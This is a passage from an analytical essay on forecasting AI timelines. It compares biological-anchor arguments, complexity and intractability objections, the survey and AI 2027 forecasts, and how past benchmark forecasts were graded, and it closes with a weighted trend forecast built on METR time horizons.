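Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thinks all of these forecasts rest on a mistake. He presents his case as an imagined argument, spanning decades, with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either one turns it into intelligence.

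On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but the second is hard to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third.

He also gives reasons to expect a brain-based figure to be too high. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. Researchers' knowledge also tends to accumulate, so the computation required should fall over time.

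Cotra's model assumed that algorithms would improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied with a rough backtest. At about the pace she assumed, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match anything deep learning achieved in 2021, which he found absurd. Later data on algorithms suggest he was right that her pace was much too slow. They support his broader view less well, because assuming a faster steady pace was enough to fix the model.

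*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defends the report as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If human engineers can use computation at least as well as evolution did, the evolutionary figure is more than they will need, whatever methods they use. They may find a method that needs less computation first, but that would only bring the date forward.

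He also takes the brain's 20 watts seriously. He would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption, and were now approaching a human's consumption. He thinks computation meets conditions like these and power does not. This seems a fair answer to the objection that choosing computation is arbitrary, though it relies more on a pattern in AI's past progress than on anything about brains.

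Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of an upper bound and said it holds only if the method being scaled up can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he doubted. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against the spirit of his guess but doesn't strictly refute it, since developers also added reasoning training and much else. Alexander judged in 2026 that the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not occurred.

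### When the milestone lies off the axis

The formula for the spread works only if some value of the measure corresponds to the milestone. Suppose a job takes two abilities and the benchmark tests only one. AI then reaches the milestone on the later of two dates, when it has both abilities. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 20 months. If the untested ability needs eight more doublings and doubles once a year, AI can't do the job until late 2034. Raising the threshold from 2,000 hours to 20,000 adds only a year, so a forecaster who did so would still predict the milestone years too early.

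METR's results on judgment are a reason to take this seriously, since models with a time horizon of a working week could not design a useful evaluation. In such a case, the trend line gives the earliest possible date, and R effectively has no upper limit.

Karnofsky's argument has the opposite structure. If any one of several routes can lead to human-level AI, it will arrive by the quickest, so a date calculated for any one route is the latest it could arrive. Both kinds of reasoning are sound, but forecasting when AI could do a whole job is difficult because it has to combine them. The job requires all of its abilities, and there may be many routes to each one.

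### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI far too early. They said faster hardware would not be enough, because someone also had to create the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they considered to do this: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

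Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make progress, and the more complicated their theories become. Passages collected in *Existential risk from AI* add that breakthroughs come at irregular intervals and sometimes force researchers to reopen questions they thought settled. They saw this pattern, rather than Moore's law, in neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research. They also thought that scanning the brain would not solve the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete anatomical diagram alone, because one also needs to know how the parts work together.

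Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated the brain's complexity. With repetition removed, the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information, and roughly half of that concerns the brain, which is less than many computer programs contain. The brain has hundreds of trillions of connections, so most of its structure must come from repeating a modest number of patterns, and researchers need to understand each pattern only once.

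This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every circuit in the brain has its own design, but it is weaker as a guide to when AI might match human intelligence. A genome's instructions work inside a living cell, and the brain they help build needs years of experience to develop. A short recipe can also be very hard to discover, just as a mathematical problem stated in a few lines can take centuries to solve.

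AI developers largely bypassed the dispute by taking the third way, building from scratch. They trained large networks whose workings they still understand poorly. Allen and Greaves had ruled this out because they thought the software required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but it evidently did not for the work that METR's tasks cover. Their bird example is also evidence against them, since engineers built aircraft long before anyone could simulate a sparrow.

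The brake that Allen and Greaves described could still be real. In a trend forecast, it would appear as new ideas getting harder to find, which developers can offset for a while with more researchers and chips. AI Impacts notes that Allen and Greaves gave no rates of progress, so readers could not tell from their article whether slow progress would still get there by 2045. METR's record now provides a rate for software tasks, and progress on them has not slowed so far. We still have no rate for the abilities that METR's tasks leave out.

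### Claims that no amount of computation is enough

A few researchers argue that human-level AI is out of reach. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time.

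Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and who can use any learning method. She must find a program that behaves as a person might slightly more often than chance would. They show that if she could always do this in a reasonable time, she could also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

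In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap between the claim and the proof. The original paper's introduction describes examples of human behaviour, but the proof in its appendix lets the examples follow any pattern that a computer could generate quickly. That includes patterns such as the output of a good cipher, which no learner could work out without the key. Much of what people do, however, follows regularities that other people pick up from limited data.

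To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely, show that this pattern is hard to learn, and account for the fact that real learning systems find some patterns much easier than others. Guerzhoy considers these fundamental barriers to this style of argument. He adds that he has not proved the opposite either, and his paper does not show that learning can produce human-level AI or that it will do so soon.

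A repaired theorem would still be of limited use to a forecaster. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, but human intelligence has a fixed size. Matching it might take more computation than any computer could perform, or an amount that is already feasible, and we can't determine which from the growth rate alone.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They regard human beings as complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, particularly in what they call non-ergodic environments, where long observation of the past doesn't reveal how often things will happen in future. They therefore conclude that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They consider rising benchmark scores poor evidence against this, because test questions leak into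 training data, many tests are badly designed, and developers work to raise the scores themselves.

Some of those complaints about benchmarks are justified, but the errors they identify are too small to overturn the trend. Excluding METR's public tasks, for example, shortened Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by only about three-quarters of one doubling. AI also doesn't have to model a person to replace one at work, which weakens the argument about complex systems. Accounting software, for instance, can do accounting without modeling an accountant. People cope imperfectly with non-ergodic environments, using finite brains, so an AI would only have to cope as well as they do to match them.

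### 2027 or 2050?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They reached that date mainly by extrapolating measures of how much AI speeds up research. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting surveys, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected that survey's milestone in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

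The survey asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Requiring every occupation makes this standard hard to meet. If there were 300 such occupations, and AI had a 99% chance of having mastered each one by some date, independently of the others, it would have only a 5% chance of having mastered them all. Real occupations overlap, so the true effect is much smaller, but AI still wouldn't meet the standard until it had mastered the last occupation.

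Changes to definitions of this kind have shifted forecasts before. In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and the first reason she listed was that she had chosen a less demanding threshold. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all remote work, but decided that automating AI research would be enough, because automation of the other work would soon follow.

The AI Futures Project also expects AI to automate everything else soon after it automates AI research. Its November update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as hard as the survey's. Adjusting the project's forecast to the survey's definition therefore closes very little of the gap. The two groups disagree about how long it would take to get from automated AI research to everything else. The project expects it to take about a year,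 while the survey's respondents expect it to take perhaps decades.

No sensible reading of the milestone requires a threshold high enough to explain a date of 2050. If the horizon is 40 hours in late 2026 and doubles at the slow pace of once every seven months, it will double about 40 times in the following 23.5 years. The threshold would then have to be some 50 trillion hours, or seven to eight years of work by everyone employed in the world. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold would have to be a number of hours with 26 digits.

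A change in slope would have to be drastic as well:

| Threshold value | Doubling time needed to arrive in mid-2050 |
|---|---|
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 31 months |
| Fifty working years (100,000 hours) | 25 months |

Even with a threshold of fifty working years, progress would have to become about 3.5 times slower than METR's long-run trend, and seven times slower than its recent one, to match the median expert's date. Someone who expects that date must expect something close to a plateau, think that the last occupations depend on abilities the chart doesn't track, or give the chart little weight. The median doesn't show which of these views the experts held, and different experts may well have held different ones.

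The AI Futures Project explained in August that its original model used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The threshold therefore did not account for anything left out of the tasks used to measure those horizons. The project's later methods, based on uplift, avoid that weakness, since a speed-up in research reflects all the work that research involves. They are less informative about law, medicine or management, where the project relies on very capable AI researchers to solve whatever is still missing.

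Two other differences widen the gap. The project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while a survey respondent could allow for regulation. The institute also collected its answers in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. At that time, even the project's most aggressive forecaster gave no better than even odds of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029, so news from the summer and autumn moved that group's dates by at least a year. The survey's condition narrows the gap, because respondents gave their dates on the assumption that the milestone comes this century, which leaves out any weight they put on later dates or on never.

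## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Many short-term forecasts about AI, unlike those for 2050, can now be checked against what happened. Some extended a trend, and others relied on judgment about what AI would soon be able to do. Most forecasters used both, which makes it harder to tell which part was wrong when a forecast missed.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in detail. The computing trend behind his predictions continued, at least for transistors, but many of them were about how people would use computers. For example, he expected people to wear networked computers in their clothes and jewellery, and to travel long distances on intelligent roads.

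*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) collected 172 of these predictions and had nine volunteers grade them. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A second group of volunteers graded 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil's own counts were 102 correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

Some of that gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The graders treated this as two predictions, and one grader marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster can raise their score by adding safe predictions like the second. Many of the predictions also depended on the same few trends, so the 172 grades represent far fewer than 172 independent tests. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his record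 hard to score.

His predictions for 2019 did worse. Volunteers judged about a quarter of them true or weakly true and about half plainly false. He had been roughly right about the growth of computing, but he couldn't work out from that which products people would want, or when.

### Steinhardt's contest

Benchmark forecasts are much easier to grade. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from professionals on the platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. They predicted the best score that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

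| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters had expected AI to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

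The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a single model can raise the record that much, the accuracy of a point forecast for a particular day depends partly on when that model is released. But the timing doesn't excuse the forecasters' ranges, which gave a score near 50% almost no chance.

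Steinhardt wondered whether the forecasters simply hadn't tried very hard. But he had paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Forecasters who had seen this miss did better. Steinhardt registered a forecast for June 2023, based partly on past trends and partly on a list of possible improvements. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the score on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the score on MMLU was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but the Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU badly for the second year in a row.

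### Experts, superforecasters and a simple rule

Also in 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to come due. For four AI questions it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
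|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four events had been independent, the superforecasters' estimates would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same improvements in language models drove all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

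Across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all their forecasts did much better than the typical individual but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. This is good evidence that people should start from the trend, but weaker evidence about AI in particular. Only some of the questions were about AI, and the algorithms did well partly because many of the others were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

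### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gathered predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. As a group they expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
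|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

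This is a much better record than the one from 2022, but the FrontierMath forecast benefited from OpenAI's announcement, halfway through the survey, of its o3 model, which scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast earlier respondents had given for a year later. Those who responded after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

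Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, the benchmark where forecasts were furthest off, many had argued that the tasks were hard, rather than extending the existing trend. On revenue, respondents did extrapolate, commonly assuming that it would double or triple in a year, but their forecasts were still far too low. The survey had also given them an old figure to start from. Yet even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

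### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Benjamin Todd, who writes about when human-level AI might arrive, joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public did worst, that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and that only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic.

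FrontierMath is Todd's clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the expert panel's median forecasts as a score of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure, and at 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed the experts' median for 2030 more than three years early. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was only 32%.

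Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd.

The evidence on time horizons is less clear. Todd reports that most panelists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. But the institute asked about METR's time horizon in a survey it ran in April and May, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the three-hour median comes from that survey, AI reached the forecast level at about the time people were answering. Their error would then reflect outdated knowledge of current AI as much as poor prediction. Todd himself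 forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's November estimate of a 40-hour 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, within his range.

The superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, as his median for the leading companies was $225 billion.

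### A problem expected to last until 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024, with more than 1,000 participants who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

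Other forecasters came closer, though few came very close:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christian Szegedy, 2020 | Computers surpass people at proving theorems by 2030 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem around 2054 |
| LEAP's experts, August and September 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 |
| Todd, 2025 | 7% chance by December 2027 |

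Szegedy, an AI researcher, based his date on an extremely crude trend. Computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he expected them to surpass people at theorem proving by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this as a joke because he had only two data points, but that the forecast now looks conservative. Many people have extrapolated from two points, and nobody collects the forecasts that failed, so his success doesn't show that two points are enough for a trend.

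Judgment could also be accurate when the forecaster knew the subject well. In May 2026, after AI had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, a mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that progress was "not about to reach a plateau" and that AI would soon solve many more problems. Todd notes that it had solved hundreds by October. However, the forecast covered only a few months, and the mathematician had just seen what the latest models could do.

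A forecaster's grade also depends on the wording of the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to solve the problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the Navier–Stokes solution, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and they gave about a one in four chance of it happening before 2030. Under the question's rules, a correct proof doesn't count until a journal publishes it, which can take years.

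Todd attributes his own 7% partly to thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That worry was sensible, and critics raise the same one about time horizons and jobs. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. One likely reason is that a computer can check a new proof much as it checks a benchmark answer, which isn't possible for the work in most jobs.

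### How fast is AI moving compared with AI 2027?

Most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known one that predicted faster progress. It combined trend extrapolation with judgment, war games and expert advice, and made enough numerical predictions for people to check its accuracy.

To compare a scenario with reality, one can work out a pace:

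pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change really took

A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they take twice as long as predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading AI companies reach $500 billion that June, about two months after publication. OpenAI got there in October, about six months after publication, so on this measure the pace was about a third.

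If a measure hasn't yet reached its predicted value, one can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The actual gain was 2.5 points and the predicted gain was 13, so progress was about 0.2 times the predicted pace, assuming the scenario's scores rose in a straight line.

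In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this method worse. Individual measures also varied widely. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while coding uplift was behind.

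The time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters had originally published, which contained a mistake. Someone who compared actual progress with the published curve would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which would put the start of that period between March and October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace. In February the forecasters expected slower growth in computation and staff to delay these dates by up to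 a year, and in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they moved their forecasts forward again.

The forecasters chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, and their median dates were later, so growth at 80% of the scenario's pace could be close to what some of them expected. They also graded themselves, but unlike Kurzweil, they gave themselves a lower mark than a sympathetic reader might have.

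### Halfway between two trends

Twelve of the 16 benchmark forecasts in Steinhardt's first year, the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and the LEAP panel were too low, two were about right, and two (SWE-bench Verified and the altered images) were too high. This count includes the forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad and the time horizon.

Todd says his own misses happened partly because he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress would last.

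Forecasts of the time horizon depend on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. A doubling every seven months would have raised the leading horizon to about 17 hours a year later, and a doubling every four months to about 43. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. In November 2026, METR estimated the horizon at about 40 hours. Even if that estimate is twice too high, the horizon grew faster than a seven-month doubling would have predicted. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had chosen to ignore the data from before 2024, which he considered unreliable, and to plan on a doubling every four months, which would have matched METR's estimate almost exactly.

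Forecasting between the two trends was still reasonable. Someone who considers them equally likely and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale will be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 whichever trend holds. But nearly all forecasters faced the same two trends, so when the faster one held, nearly all of their forecasts were too low.

Todd's other mistake was to think that benchmark scores rise by a similar number of points each year. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady growth in capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each year. At low scores the odds are almost the same as the score, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

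FrontierMath gives a rough test of this. Between late November 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7%, a 34-fold increase in the odds over 13 months. Nine more months at that rate gives 89% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started one month later, from o3's 24%, would have predicted 55% by the same method. Using the right scale helps, but the forecast can still depend on whether the data include one sudden jump.

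### Jobs and output

Forecasts about the wider economy did not share this error. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now, and so far it has had little. They deserve only modest credit, since predicting little change over a year or two is usually safe. Still, anyone who correctly predicted the benchmark scores but assumed that jobs would disappear at the same speed would have been badly wrong.

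AI companies' revenue is very different from AI's effect on total output. Revenue of $100 billion a year was far above most forecasts but is only about 0.1% of world output. AI use at work also grew a little faster than forecast. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. We can't infer much from either result about how many tasks AI can take over completely.

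In the AI Digest survey, forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Which forecasts get graded

A different collection of forecasts can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

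The ledger and Todd's review are compatible. People who make high-profile predictions tend to be bold, whereas the median of a panel leaves out the boldest answers. The ledger also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so under a strict six-month deadline, anything that arrived in the seventh month is a miss. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18, which means progress ran at between a third of the predicted pace and the full pace.

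Sceptics' predictions can also be a biased selection. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached, to correct what he saw as "irrational exuberance". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he repeats his promise to grade them every January for 32 years. He chose claims on which he thought other people were too optimistic, so his predictions provide little evidence about whether people are too optimistic in general. But his long schedule is a strength, because it will cover slow periods as well as fast ones.

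Todd's review covers only 18 months, all of them on the faster trend. If progress had returned to its older pace in 2025, forecasters who predicted a pace between the two trends would now look too optimistic. The two years before that don't provide an independent check either, since several of these exercises covered the same benchmarks and some people took part in more than one.

A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree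 by decades about when AI will do most people's jobs.

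## How should a trend-based AI forecast be stated?

AI forecasts usually reach the public as a single year, without the trend behind it, the forecaster's definition of the predicted event, or the chance that the event will come much later. Two forecasters who accept the same data can still publish different years, and readers who see only the years can't tell whether the forecasters disagree about AI or only about definitions.

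### What a forecaster needs to state

A forecaster should name the tasks as well as the measure, because time horizons may differ between types of task by as much as the forecast growth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at about 20 times METR's figure. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it put the horizon at a third to a half of METR's figure. If those ratios applied to the current 40 hours, the leading models would have a horizon of 800 hours on easily checked tasks and 13 to 20 hours on the companies' own work. The gap between 13 and 800 hours is about six doublings, slightly more than the 5.6 between 40 hours and the forecast 2,000.

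A forecast that uses a doubling time should state the years of data used to estimate it. Starting METR's fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. A forecaster who publishes only the shorter doubling time has judged that the change in 2024 will last, and should say so.

Forecasters should also list the curves they tried, including the ones that turn test results into a horizon. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the success curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Barry's sensitivity analysis for METR then compared several curves by hiding a family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. A curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, ahead of METR's, which gives each model a separate slope. A 20% error moves a date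 by only one or two months, but readers can't know that unless the forecaster lists the alternatives.

The range around the forecast date should be based on backtests as well as the fit. METR's confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but METR calculates them as if the human completion times were exact. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. Neither version accounts for a change in the trend. A 10% error in a seven-month doubling time moves the forecast date for a 2,000-hour time horizon by four months, whereas the record of other technologies suggested a standard deviation of about 2.2 years.

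A forecaster who gives a single threshold value makes the least certain input look like a definition. The threshold is hard to choose partly because the milestones are vague. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, Toby Ord forecasts AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that people could argue for years about whether AI had reached that point. Ord replied that with a crisp milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters end up arguing about the last 1%, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons. A fairly simple remedy in a trend forecast is to put weight on several thresholds.

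A forecaster should state the conditions they assume and the observations that would change their mind. Otherwise, they can reinterpret any result as roughly what they expected. For example, starting from a horizon of 40 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time leads to about 400 hours in December 2027, and a seven-month doubling time leads to about 130. If METR's estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a reading of 400 hours would be about 3.7 times as likely at the faster pace. Someone who had given the two paces even odds would then put 79% on the faster one. A reading of 230 hours would hardly change their odds.

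The AI Futures Project had published its model's probabilities in advance. When METR's assessment implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model, Lifland and colleagues could hardly avoid concluding that the model was wrong.

### The running example with weights

The milestone is still AI that can do all of a software engineer's work, and the extrapolation starts from a horizon of 40 hours on 1 December 2026. Doubling times of 3.6 months and seven months get equal weight. The threshold has a 20% probability of being a working month (167 hours), 50% of being a working year (2,000 hours) and 30% of being ten working years (20,000 hours).

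If the trend has a 10% chance of ending each year, and ends in a permanent plateau, the chance that the plateau begins within two years is 19%. This is close to what Lindy's law gives for a trend that began in 2019.

The last weight covers the possibility that no time horizon corresponds to the milestone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, although two of them rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A weight of 30% seems reasonable, though it may be low. All of these weights are judgments, and readers can substitute their own.

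Each pair of assumptions gives an arrival date and a chance that the trend lasts until then:

| Threshold value | Arrival at 3.6 months per doubling | Chance the trend lasts | Arrival at 7 months per doubling | Chance the trend lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | July 2027 | 94% | February 2028 | 88% |
| 2,000 hours | August 2028 | 84% | March 2030 | 71% |
| 20,000 hours | August 2029 | 75% | February 2032 | 58% |

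Three of the six dates fall before the end of 2028. If the milestone lies on the measure, the chance of arrival by then is

0.5·0.2·0.94 + 0.5·0.5·0.84 + 0.5·0.2·0.88 = 0.39

Multiplying by 0.7, the chance that the milestone lies on the measure, gives 27%. The same calculation gives 48% by the end of 2030 and 54% by the end of 2035. However long the trend lasts, this part of the forecast cannot exceed 70%.

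The other 30% needs a separate judgment, since a milestone that isn't on the trend line can't be dated from it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of arrival in those cases by the end of 2028, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. These are guesses, based on little more than the idea that a missing ability could take years to develop. Including them brings the total probabilities to 29%, 52% and 66%.

The table so far gives each cell an exact date, which is unrealistic. Letting the yearly gain also vary at random by 1.3 doublings, the shock that the cost data suggested for AI at its slower pace, changes individual cells a lot. The chance of reaching 2,000 hours by the end of 2030 at the slower pace falls from 71% to 58%, and the chance of reaching 20,000 hours rises from zero to 19%. But the totals move by no more than about a percentage point, because the different thresholds and doubling times already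 spread the dates out. The backtest range matters much more for a forecaster who uses one line and one threshold.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what the answer depends on:

| Change | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 52% | 66% |
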